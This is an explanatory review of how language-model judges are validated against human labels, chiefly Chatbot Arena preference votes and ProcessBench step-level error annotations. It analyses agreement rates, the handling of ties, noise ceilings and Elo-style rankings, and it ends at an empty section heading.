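# Crowdsourced preference votes and step-level error benchmarks as ground truth for language model judges

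## Judges, solvers and the human labels used to check them

Language models now grade much of what other language models write. This practice, called "LLM-as-a-judge", spread because models produce text faster than people can read it and because most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. Model graders make mistakes, so researchers check them, mostly by comparing their verdicts with human ones. Two widely used sources of human verdicts are Chatbot Arena, a public website that collects votes on which of two chatbot replies is better, and ProcessBench, a set of model-written solutions to mathematics problems in which experts have marked where each solution first goes wrong.

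On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer before learning which models wrote them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) prints two replies that show what such a choice can look like. The user had asked about the US Federal Reserve buying bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model with no training in conversation, wrote three nearly identical lines about the money supply. Vicuna-13B, a version of the same model fine-tuned on users' chats, wrote short paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. Most people would probably vote for Vicuna, and their votes would accurately record their preference. But they might not notice that its paragraph on interest rates is backwards. It says mortgage rates rise when the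 Fed buys bonds, whereas such purchases tend to push rates down.

A ProcessBench label instead marks the first wrong step in a solution. One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution, by a small Alibaba model, first notes that the cosine repeats every 360°, then subtracts 360 from 568 to get 208. Both steps are correct. The next paragraph claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and so turns cos 208° into cos(−28°). This is wrong because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ, and it leads the solution towards 28 instead of the right answer, 152. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives this solution the label 2, which means the third paragraph because steps are counted from 0.

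### The basic terms

A *solver* is a language model that produces an answer or solution. A *judge* is a language model that assesses another model's output by picking the better of two answers, giving a score or locating an error. The same model can serve as either.

A *pairwise vote* is one person's choice between two answers to the same prompt, sometimes with the option of a tie. A *step label* is a person's judgment about one step of a written solution, or about which step is the first wrong one. ProcessBench uses the second kind. In its *first-error task*, a judge is given a solution split into n steps and must return the number of the earliest wrong step, from 0 to n − 1, or −1 if every step is correct.

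The task stops at the first error because correctness becomes hard to define after it. Suppose a step computes x = 2 when x should be 3, and the following steps apply valid algebra to the 2. Two careful annotators could reasonably label those steps differently, because the algebra is valid but doesn't help solve the problem.

Two types of judge attempt the first-error task. A *process reward model* is specially trained on examples with a label for each step, and outputs a score or a verdict of right or wrong for every step. To turn scores into a single answer, the experimenter sets a threshold and takes the earliest step that scores below it. A *critic model* is a general language model prompted to check the solution step by step and return the number of the earliest faulty paragraph. It can write out its reasoning before answering.

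A *reference answer* is the answer recorded as correct for a problem. It matters a good deal whether annotators and judges see it.

### Three forms of judging

Zheng and colleagues described three ways of using a judge in 2023, and these remain the usual ones.

In *pairwise comparison*, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Chatbot Arena visitors do the same task, so it is easy to count how often their verdicts match the judge's. The 2023 prompt told the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The drawback of pairwise comparison is the large number of possible pairs. For each question, k solvers give k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten solvers and 190 for twenty.

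In *single-answer scoring*, the judge reads one answer and gives it a mark, from 1 to 10 in the 2023 prompt, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of solvers. Comparing the marks afterwards gives pairwise verdicts. But a ten-point scale may not separate two answers of similar quality, and absolute marks are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

In *grading against a reference*, the judge also sees a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the set-up for question answering as v = LLM(q, r, c), where q is the question, r the reference answer, c the solver's candidate answer and v the verdict. An ideal judge marks c against the r it is given. This form can be combined with the other two, for example when a judge sees the worked answer to a mathematics problem while comparing two solutions.

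Giving a judge a reference answer can also introduce errors, however. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a paper on grading short answers, reports that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges that rely on references alone give low marks to correct answers the references omit. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what the same judge saw. References helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, where many different summaries are acceptable, showing the judge the original article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that point at a real defect. Adding a correct reference summary next to the article removed 82% of that gain. The judge presumably treats departures from the reference as faults, although a summary can differ from the reference and still be acceptable.

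### Preference and fact

The two kinds of human label differ in the same way as sums and summaries. Another pair of replies from the 2023 paper is about business etiquette in Japan. Both cover bowing, business cards, punctuality and gifts, but one adds a section on dress and a tip about learning some Japanese, while the other adds a section on indirect communication. Someone packing a suitcase may be better served by the first, and someone preparing for a negotiation by the second. There may be no fact about which reply is better beyond what the people who ask such questions prefer. If so, the votes are part of what makes one reply better, as well as a measure of it.

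If all the annotators had accepted the third paragraph, they would all have been wrong, because the cosine identity is false. Whether a step is correct does not depend on its label, so it makes sense to ask how many step labels are mistaken.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that the standard way to check a judge assumes each item has a single correct rating. Researchers collect several human ratings of each item, combine them into one "gold" label, and measure the *agreement rate*, the share of items on which the judge and the label match. The assumption often fails for properties such as helpfulness, because reasonable people disagree about, say, how long a helpful answer should be.

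They separate three things that a spread of human ratings can contain. People may read the task differently. They may slip through inattention. And a person who finds more than one option acceptable may have to pick one anyway because the form demands it. For an item i they write

O = F(Eθ*),

where θ* is the distribution of what raters would consistently endorse if they were careful and could tick every acceptable option, E holds the probabilities of the various slips, F describes how people with several acceptable options choose among them, and O is the distribution of ratings that the researcher actually sees.

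An invented example shows how F can change a vote. Suppose half of all raters find only answer A acceptable, 20% find only B acceptable, and 30% find both acceptable. Raters make no mistakes and cannot vote for a tie. If the 30% split evenly, A wins by 65 to 35. If they all choose A because it is longer, A wins by 80 to 20, even though the raters' opinions of which answers are acceptable are the same in both cases.

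For a preference, the spread in θ* is part of what the researcher wants to measure. If 60% of users prefer A, a 60–40 split is the correct finding, and the 40% are not errors. For a step label with one right answer, θ* should put all its weight on that answer, and any spread in the annotators' marks is a sign that someone made a mistake. Disagreement between a judge and one voter may therefore only reflect a difference in taste, but if a judge and an annotator name different first errors, at least one of them is wrong, and it could be the annotator.

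In practice, the distinction between preference and correctness labels is not always clear. ProcessBench counts a missing "necessary" justification as an error, but how much justification a proof needs depends partly on the reader. Chatbot Arena users can ask arithmetic questions, and a voter may genuinely prefer a fluent reply even though its total is wrong.

### Why a judge needs checking

In an early test in 2023, Zheng and colleagues had LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B answer ten elementary arithmetic questions, then asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to compare the answers. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments. The researchers counted a judgment as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

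| What the judge's prompt contained | Failures out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The default instructions | 14 |
| An added instruction to solve the problem first | 6 |
| GPT-4's own answer, produced separately, as a reference | 3 |

One question concerned a man who buys five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. The total is $280. One solver answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly worked out the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, wrote that they add up to $295, and declared the second answer right. It got $280 when given the same question without the solvers' answers.

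GPT-4 could do the arithmetic, but the wrong answer in its prompt led it to miscalculate. Telling the judge to solve the problem first helped less than one might expect, because the solvers' answers were still in the prompt and GPT-4 sometimes reproduced their mistakes in its own working. Generating its answer in a separate session and pasting it in as a reference worked better. Ten questions is a tiny sample and GPT-4 is long out of date, so the figures are of historical interest only, but they did establish that a model that can solve a problem can still fail to grade it correctly.

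Later models no longer struggle with simple arithmetic word problems, but they still grade solutions less well than they solve problems. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), a study of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, gave three model graders the correct marking scheme, a verified solution and a sample evaluation. Two of them, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, still inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. The third, o4-mini, came much closer to the human marks, though it favoured solutions by models from OpenAI, its own developer. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which uses real students' work, includes cases where the judge correctly identifies the student's key error but still awards too many points, which suggests that finding a mistake and deciding how many points to deduct are separate skills.

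*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. The study damaged the reasoning in correct solutions to mathematics problems but kept the final answers valid, for example by shuffling the steps, deleting an essential one, or substituting a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the damaged solutions. All nine could solve the original problems at least 94.7% of the time, but GPT 5 flagged only 51.6% of the damaged solutions, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, flagged 83.4%. When the final answer was also wrong, every model caught at least 97.4% of the bad solutions.

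Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to judges working out the answer, seeing that it matches, and accepting the reasoning without checking it. In open-weight models, whose internals researchers can inspect, they replaced the internal activations that a valid final answer produces with those from an invalid one, and a substantial share of the verdicts flipped. This is almost the reverse of the 2023 failure, in which GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer over its own arithmetic. The newer models rely so heavily on their own arithmetic that they don't read the text closely enough. A judge with this habit would do very well on a test that scored only final answers, so labels on the steps are needed to expose it.

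According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's output as ground truth or adjust it with rules of thumb, without modelling how often the judge is wrong.

### Annotation budgets

The obvious remedy is to have people label more of the output, but human labels are expensive. An *annotation budget* is the number of human labels a project can afford. For their expert comparisons in 2023, Zheng and colleagues paid participants, mostly graduate students, $20 to judge 20 questions, which is a dollar a question and about $35 an hour. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts the price of a model's verdict at a cent or less, so a human judgment cost about a hundred times as much. Chatbot Arena's volunteers vote for free, but it cannot tell them which questions to ask.

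Step labels are even scarcer, because few people can make them. Sun and colleagues also tested 195 American adults on school-level problems. The participants missed the flaw in about a quarter of the damaged solutions, and did little better than chance when the damage was a missing step. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics. Even these annotators hesitated over competition problems when they were unsure of the correct solution, which hurt both speed and quality, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that human evaluation gets more expensive as chains of reasoning lengthen. More money alone will not solve the problem because, as they also note, evaluators near the limits of expert ability may themselves need a model's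 help to find errors. Labels made with such help are no longer fully independent of the systems they are meant to check.

Current research uses small budgets of human labels. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) uses 32 to 512, and *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses 300 to 500. The number of labels can exceed the number of items labeled. In one dataset in *Beyond Hard Labels*, 500 judgments means five people's opinions on each of 100 sentences.

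If a judge agrees with human labels 80% of the time, a random sample of 32 labels estimates that rate to within about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 512 labels, the margin is about 3.5 points. A team with 32 labels could not tell a good judge from a mediocre one, so it matters which items people label. *Metric Match* (2026) studies which texts people should score, on a fixed labelling budget, so that the measured relation between human and machine scores is as close as possible to the true one. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) studies the corresponding problem for solvers, which is to find the best model for a task with as few labelled queries as possible.

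## How crowdsourced preference votes are collected and what they record

Chatbot Arena began in April 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, and since January 2026 the site and its company have been called Arena. In June 2026 its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the platform had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million visitors a month. That is about one vote for every nine conversations, partly because the site also offers ordinary chat without voting.

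### Casting a vote

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang and colleagues (2024) explain that they left the platform's prompt box empty to collect the kinds of questions people really ask. Visitors who can't decide between the two anonymous answers may keep chatting with both models. Before the models' names appear, visitors can vote that the first answer is better, the second is better, the two tie, or both are bad.

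Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Visitors can also compare two models they have chosen by name, but Arena uses those votes only for research. Responses sometimes reveal a model's identity by mentioning who made it, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations containing words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic".

Chiang and colleagues ask visitors to compare two answers rather than grade each one, because it is hard to get so many strangers to apply the same grading scale. Nobody tells the visitors what "better" means. One may run the code in both answers, while another picks the explanation that is easier to follow, but their votes look the same in the data.

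Since a redesign in May 2025, visitors have been able to continue the same chat after voting. Two newly drawn models write the next replies, and both see the winning reply from the previous round as part of the conversation. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model sees the earlier reply from its own side of the screen. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, about 70% of votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes. Google's Gemini models won less often in later rounds than in first rounds. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop from the first round to the second was much smaller when the reply carried over from the first round also came from a Gemini model. Later votes therefore partly measure how well a model continues text that a different model wrote.

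Anyone can vote as often as they like, which invites careless or malicious voting. Chiang and colleagues tried a statistical filter that compares each visitor's votes with past votes on the same pairs of models and flags visitors whose pattern is improbable. They tested it on 25 ordinary visitors and 25 whose prompts were plainly junk, such as "hi" repeated a hundred times. A strict setting caught 13 of the 25 junk voters and wrongly flagged one ordinary voter. A looser setting caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight.

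### The released votes

Most of the 82 million votes are not public. LMSYS, the research group that launched the site, published the first batch in mid-2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) describes 33,000 conversations between more than 13,000 users and 20 models from April to June of that year. Each record has the two model names, the full text of both conversations, the vote, an anonymised user ID, the language, the time and several tags for offensive content. LMSYS left many offensive conversations in so that safety researchers could study them, and warned against training a chatbot on the data without filtering it. Anyone who reuses the answers must follow the terms of use of the model that wrote them.

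In May 2024 LMSYS (2024) released over 55,000 more conversations for a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. Entrants competed for $100,000 in prizes by predicting which answers users would prefer in a hidden set of about 25,000 conversations. Chiang and colleagues had also promised to publish more than 100,000 votes, and a 100k release followed.

The 140k release holds the votes from April to July 2025. Each record identifies the session and gives the vote's position in it, the outcome, the conversation with each model and everything said in earlier rounds. It also includes counts of length and formatting, and tags for categories such as mathematics and creative writing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for the same data, reports 128,287 comparisons among 53 models and a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which permits any reuse with credit.

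Arena has weakened its written commitment to share data since then. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* committed the company to sharing every vote behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, though not every prompt. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, commits it only to releasing "a fraction" of its data.

The mix of prompts has changed considerably between releases. Up to January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English, and the average conversation had 1.3 turns. By mid-2025, slightly more than half were in English, about a quarter involved coding and 7% involved mathematics. A judge's scores on the 2023 and 2025 votes therefore come from different tests, even though both sets of votes are called Arena.

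French made up less than 2% of the early conversations. The French government runs a similar site, compar:ia, to collect and publish votes on conversations held mainly in French.

### MT-Bench, a controlled alternative

Zheng and colleagues collected a second set of votes in 2023 under much tighter control. They wrote a set of 80 questions called MT-Bench, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and reasoning. Every question has a follow-up. For example, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models, from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered all 80 questions.

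The 58 voters, mostly graduate students, each judged at least 20 questions. They voted once after the first answer and again after the follow-up. Unlike Arena visitors, they had written instructions, which were almost identical to the prompt Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 as a judge. The instructions listed the qualities to weigh and told voters to ignore length and use the tie button sparingly. Voters could skip up to five questions if they weren't confident, and for some mathematics and reasoning questions they could look at a reference solution.

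This produced about 3,300 votes. Six models make 15 pairs, so 80 questions with two turns each give 2,400 possible comparisons, and the votes average about 1.4 per comparison. Several people voted on some of the comparisons, so the votes can be used to measure how often two people agree, which is rarely possible with Arena's votes.

MT-Bench voters who disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its reasoning and asked whether it was reasonable. They found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This procedure is a flaw because a vote changed in this way is no longer independent of GPT-4, and counting it would make GPT-4 look like a better judge than it is.

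### From votes to a ranking

The simplest way to rank solvers would be by *win rate*, the share of comparisons each one wins. But a solver that mostly met weak opponents would look better than it is. Arena instead uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that gives each solver i a strength βᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

Equal strengths give 50%, and only the difference between them matters. To get familiar-looking numbers, leaderboards usually multiply the strengths by 400/ln 10, about 174, and add a constant. In terms of the resulting scores R, the formula becomes

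P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)),

which is the scale of Elo ratings in chess. If one solver has a score of 1300 and another has 1200, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56. The stronger solver's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%.

The computer starts from the votes and looks for the strengths that make them most probable. With only two models, if the first wins 64 votes out of 100, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or about 100 points. With so few votes, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30 to 170 points. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. If all 1,000 were against the same opponent and split in the same proportion, the interval would shrink to about 78 to 122 points.

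With more than two solvers, the model can also predict votes between pairs that were never compared. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, then A scores 200 points above C, and the model predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C. This works only if one score per solver is enough to capture voters' preferences. It may not be, since people might prefer C's short answers to A's long ones. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may be wrong for some pairs, and they compute their error margins by a method that remains valid in that case. The scores are then the best summary of the votes that a single scale can give, but they don't necessarily predict the result for any given pair well.

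The number of votes needed also depends on how models are paired. Chiang and colleagues developed a rule that favours the pairings expected to reduce uncertainty the most. In a simulation, random pairing needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate every pair's win rate to a set precision, but only 5% more to estimate the Bradley–Terry scores. Arena's current policy usually gives publicly available models an equal chance of selection, with some adjustments. Whatever the rule, Arena gives less weight to votes on pairs it shows more often, so that frequent pairings do not distort the scores.

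Adding 500 points to every model's score would leave the predictions unchanged, so one score also has to be fixed as an anchor. In its 2025 analysis, LMArena set an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and measured the others relative to it. According to Arena, the average score of the leading text models has risen from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. With a gap of more than 400 points, the recent leaders would be expected to win over nine in ten votes against those of 2023.

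The basic formula has only wins and losses, so analysts often count a tie as half a win for each side. How to count a "both bad" vote is less obvious. Stanford AIMS Lab's version of the data scores a tie as 0.5 but a "both bad" vote as 0, the same as a loss. Results from two papers may not be directly comparable if they handled these votes differently.

### Checking the crowd against experts

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes by asking experts to judge some of the same battles. They randomly selected 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, faced either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley, read the prompts and answers without knowing which models had written the answers. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

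The crowd agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the two experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the crowd's votes are of decent quality. They attribute the disagreement between experts mostly to prompts with no single right answer, and the crowd's lower agreement mostly to factual errors that voters missed.

Both match-ups were lopsided, however, which inflates agreement. In the battles with Llama-2-13B, GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of the time with the crowd and 89.4% with the first expert. Two raters who favoured it at those rates would agree on 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75%, of battles even if their votes were independent. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for every pair of raters, counting ties as half a win for each side.

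| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Raters | Agreement | Agreement expected from unrelated votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

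On average, the crowd agreed with an expert only five or six percentage points more often than unrelated votes would. For one of the four crowd–expert pairs, agreement was no higher than for unrelated votes. The samples are small, and most of these rates have a margin of error of around seven points, so no individual row is strong evidence. The explanation about missed errors also fits the match-up against Llama-2-13B better than the one against GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts agreed with each other far more than with the crowd in the first, but there was hardly any difference in the second.

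The crowd still correctly favored the stronger model by a wide margin. The check therefore gives good support for using votes to rank models of very unequal strength, but much weaker support for treating each vote as the correct answer for its prompt, as people do when they test a judge against votes. It also included no battles between closely matched models, which a careful reader would find hardest to judge.

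The groups also differed in how strongly they preferred GPT-4-Turbo. On the Arena scale, the crowd's 81.2% against Llama-2-13B is a lead of 254 points, and the first expert's 89.4% is a lead of 370. If some voters click carelessly, their votes split more evenly, which narrows the gap between the two models' scores but can leave their order unchanged.

### What one row contains

Each row in the released data normally holds one person's vote on one pair of answers. Prompts almost never recur across pairs of models, so there is rarely a second vote to compare it with. Researchers can pool thousands of votes to estimate how often one model beats another, because the same models are compared repeatedly, but they can't do this for a single prompt. If 70% of visitors would prefer the first answer, there is still a 30% chance that the one visitor who votes will choose the second, and the row will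 record a win for that answer.

The row doesn't include the reason for the vote. A visitor may have chosen an answer because it was correct, because it was polite, or because the other one took too long to read. It also doesn't record whether the visitor knew anything about the subject or checked any facts. A "both bad" vote is a little more informative than the other options because it rejects both answers, but it doesn't identify what was wrong with either.

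The voters volunteered and chose their own questions. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and warned that questions typed into a chat page may not resemble those in specialised or commercial use. Zheng and colleagues noted in the 2023 paper that their votes combine accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single judgement of helpfulness, and largely leave out safety.

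Visitors cast the votes, but language models assign the category tags in each row. In 2025 LMArena replaced the model it used for tagging, and the share of prompts tagged as "instruction following" fell sharply, largely because the new model was stricter. LMArena had chosen the replacement by comparing candidates with "gold" labels from four other language models, where a tag counted as true if at least two of the four assigned it. So a researcher who reports how well a judge does on mathematics prompts, for example, is relying on language models to decide which prompts are mathematics.

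## Studies of agreement between judges and human voters

In the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 preferred the same answer as human voters. They reported agreement of more than 80%, about the same as between two people. This figure covers only comparisons on which both GPT-4 and the voter gave a clear verdict. Later studies with newer judges and harder comparisons have found much lower agreement.

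### The 2023 study

Zheng and colleagues used their MT-Bench votes and a random sample of about 3,000 single-turn votes from Chatbot Arena's first month. The Arena votes came from 2,114 IP addresses and covered GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and several small open models, such as Vicuna, Alpaca and Dolly.

GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. The researchers counted a win only if GPT-4 chose the same answer both times, and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. They then computed the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen voter agree on a randomly chosen item, once for all items and once for only those where neither verdict was a tie. The table gives the number of votes behind each rate in brackets.

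| Votes | Raters compared | Ties dropped | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first answer | GPT-4 and a voter | 85% (859) | 66% (1,343) |
| MT-Bench, first answer | Two voters | 81% (479) | 63% (721) |
| MT-Bench, follow-up | GPT-4 and a voter | 85% (864) | 66% (1,325) |
| MT-Bench, follow-up | Two voters | 82% (474) | 67% (707) |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 and a visitor | 87% (1,944) | 64% (3,066) |
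| Chatbot Arena | Claude and a visitor | 84% (1,475) | 53% (3,062) |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-3.5 and a visitor | 83% (1,567) | 54% (3,061) |
| Any | Random guessing | 50% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with MT-Bench voters slightly more often than the voters agreed with each other when ties were excluded. When ties were included, GPT-4's agreement rate with voters was three percentage points higher than the rate among voters for first answers and one point lower for follow-ups.

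Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with single-answer scoring. On first answers, it agreed with human voters 85% of the time when ties were dropped, matching direct comparison, but only 60% of the time when ties were counted, because two answers often get the same score.

### What dropping ties does to the score

The 87% agreement rate covers only the 1,944 of 3,066 Arena items (63%) without a tie. Based on the published rates, GPT-4 and the visitor agreed on about 1,962 items in total (64% of 3,066), including about 1,691 without a tie (87% of 1,944). They therefore agreed on about 271 of the 1,122 excluded items, or 24%.

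Dropping items where the visitor voted for a tie makes sense, because there is no preferred answer for the judge to find. But a verdict that changes with the order of the answers is a mistake by the judge, and dropping it leaves that mistake out of the judge's score.

Dropping ties narrowed the gap between judges. Claude and GPT-3.5 were ten or eleven points behind GPT-4 with ties counted, but three or four points behind with ties dropped. All three judges were compared with essentially the same visitors' votes, so the extra items dropped for Claude and GPT-3.5 must come from the judges' own ties and reversals. If ties are dropped, a judge that gives a clear verdict only on the most obvious pairs could get a nearly perfect score.

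Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B on 20,000 Arena votes. The trained model agreed with Arena voters 85.5% of the time when ties were excluded, almost as often as GPT-4, but only 56.8% of the time when ties were included.

Reversals are also most common when the two answers are close in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but in 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude, which were closer in strength. Dropping reversals therefore mostly removes the difficult comparisons. Among the comparisons that remain, agreement with human voters still depends heavily on the gap between the two models. It was about 70% for models with similar win rates and nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

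Newer judges still sometimes change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair in both orders. In the hard version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so their quality was similar. The best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave inconsistent verdicts on nearly a quarter of these difficult pairs. People who took the same test were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs in complex tasks. Arena visitors see each pair only once, so votes that would have changed with the order can't be identified and dropped.

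### A newer judge with no option to tie

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, tested GPT-5.2 on the 55k release of Arena votes. They removed the votes that visitors had marked as ties, which left 39,716, and asked GPT-5.2 to reply with a single letter for the better answer. It matched the visitor's choice 68.34% of the time.

GPT-5.2 is a far stronger model than the GPT-4 of 2023, yet it scored almost 19 points lower. Part of the gap arises because GPT-5.2 had to give a verdict on every pair and GPT-4 did not. About 28% of the votes in the 55k release were ties. If the share was the same in the 2023 sample, about 2,210 visitors expressed a preference, and GPT-4 gave no clear verdict on about 265 of those items. If GPT-4 had guessed on them and got half right, its agreement would have fallen from 87% to about 83%. So having to judge every pair probably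 explains four or five points of the gap.

Much of the remaining gap is probably due to the models that wrote the answers. Many of the 2023 comparisons involved weak models whose answers were often repetitive or confused. The 55k release covers 70 models, including later and stronger ones. GPT-5.2's 68% agreement is close to GPT-4's 70% on evenly matched pairs.

Style also matters more when both answers are fluent and roughly correct, because the choice then depends on things like length, tone and layout, and people's tastes in these differ. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) tested judges on similar votes and found that those with fewer than 7 billion parameters did no better than a rule that always picks the longer answer. Xu and Sun may also have lowered GPT-5.2's score by a few points by prompting it for a verdict without written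 reasoning first.

GPT-5.2 agreed with human voters more often, 72.05% of the time, on the 5,360 comparisons that included GPT-4-1106-Preview, the model with the most comparisons. But that model won 76% of its comparisons, so a judge could have exceeded GPT-5.2's agreement rate without reading the answers, by always picking that model. GPT-5.2 could not have followed this rule because it didn't know which model had written which answer.

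Xu and Sun report a correlation of only 0.18 between the judge's choices and the visitors' on these comparisons. Combined with the other figures, this implies that GPT-5.2 picked GPT-4-1106-Preview about 80% of the time. If the judge and the visitors had voted at the same rates but independently of each other, they would have agreed on about 66% of the comparisons, only six points less than they actually did.

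### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect judge would disagree with some votes, because voters disagree with each other. The *noise ceiling* is the highest agreement rate a judge could reach with these votes. The 81% agreement between MT-Bench voters is an estimate of this ceiling.

Suppose that most people would prefer one of the two answers on every item, and that each voter picks this answer with probability a, independently of other voters. Two voters agree if both pick it or if neither does, so

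a² + (1 − a)² = 0.81.

This gives a ≈ 0.89. A judge that always picked the majority's answer would therefore match a single voter about 89% of the time. If a judge picks the majority's answer with probability j, its agreement with a single voter is

ja + (1 − j)(1 − a).

GPT-4's agreement rate was 85%, which gives j ≈ 0.94. Under these assumptions, GPT-4 picked the answer most people would prefer on about 94% of items, and most of its disagreements with voters occurred because the voter departed from the majority view. This also explains how GPT-4 could agree with voters more often than they agreed with each other. Either voter in a pair can depart from the majority view, and each does so about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% for GPT-4.

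Zheng and colleagues used another method to estimate the ceiling. They compared each voter with the majority vote on the same item and found 90% to 91% agreement. This result may be mostly arithmetic, in which case it does little to confirm the 89%. When an item has only two votes, both voters match the majority if they agree, and Zheng and colleagues count an even split as half a match. With 81% agreement between voters, two-vote items would therefore give 0.81 + 0.19/2, or 90.5%, regardless of the voters' quality. MT-Bench has only about 1.4 votes per comparison, so few items can have had three or more votes.

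The assumption that voters are equally reliable on every item is unrealistic. Suppose instead that people are unanimous on 62% of items and evenly split on the other 38%. Two voters would still agree 81% of the time (0.62 + 0.38/2), but a perfect judge would also match a voter only 81% of the time, because it could do no better than chance on the evenly split items. For other mixtures of easy and contested items that produce 81% agreement between voters, a perfect judge would match a voter between 81% and at most 89% of the time, as long as voters' choices on each item are independent.

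Voters' errors may not be independent. Two voters may both miss the same false statement because the answer containing it is well written, and a judge that catches the mistake then loses a point for disagreeing with them. Because the calculation treats the majority's choice as correct, it can't detect this shared error, and it would give too much credit to a judge misled by the same features.

There is no comparable figure for Arena, where prompts rarely repeat, but Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, provide a rough one. They labelled 200 comparisons in French and English themselves and compared their choices with the visitors' votes. They measured the match with *Cohen's kappa*,

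κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the agreement rate and c is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Theirs was 0.2. If both sides choose evenly between two options, c is 50%, and a kappa of 0.2 corresponds to 60% agreement. Putting 0.60 into the first equation in place of 0.81 gives a ceiling of about 72%.

The best of the ten judge set-ups that Lushtaku and colleagues tested on recent English votes had a kappa of 0.17, or 58% to 59% agreement on the same scale. By the same reasoning, it picked the majority's choice about 69% of the time, slightly less often than a person would. These conversions are approximate because the sample is small (200 comparisons) and the votes include ties. But they suggest that a judge could match fewer than 60% of recent Arena votes and still be about as good as a single human voter.

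### Single items and rankings

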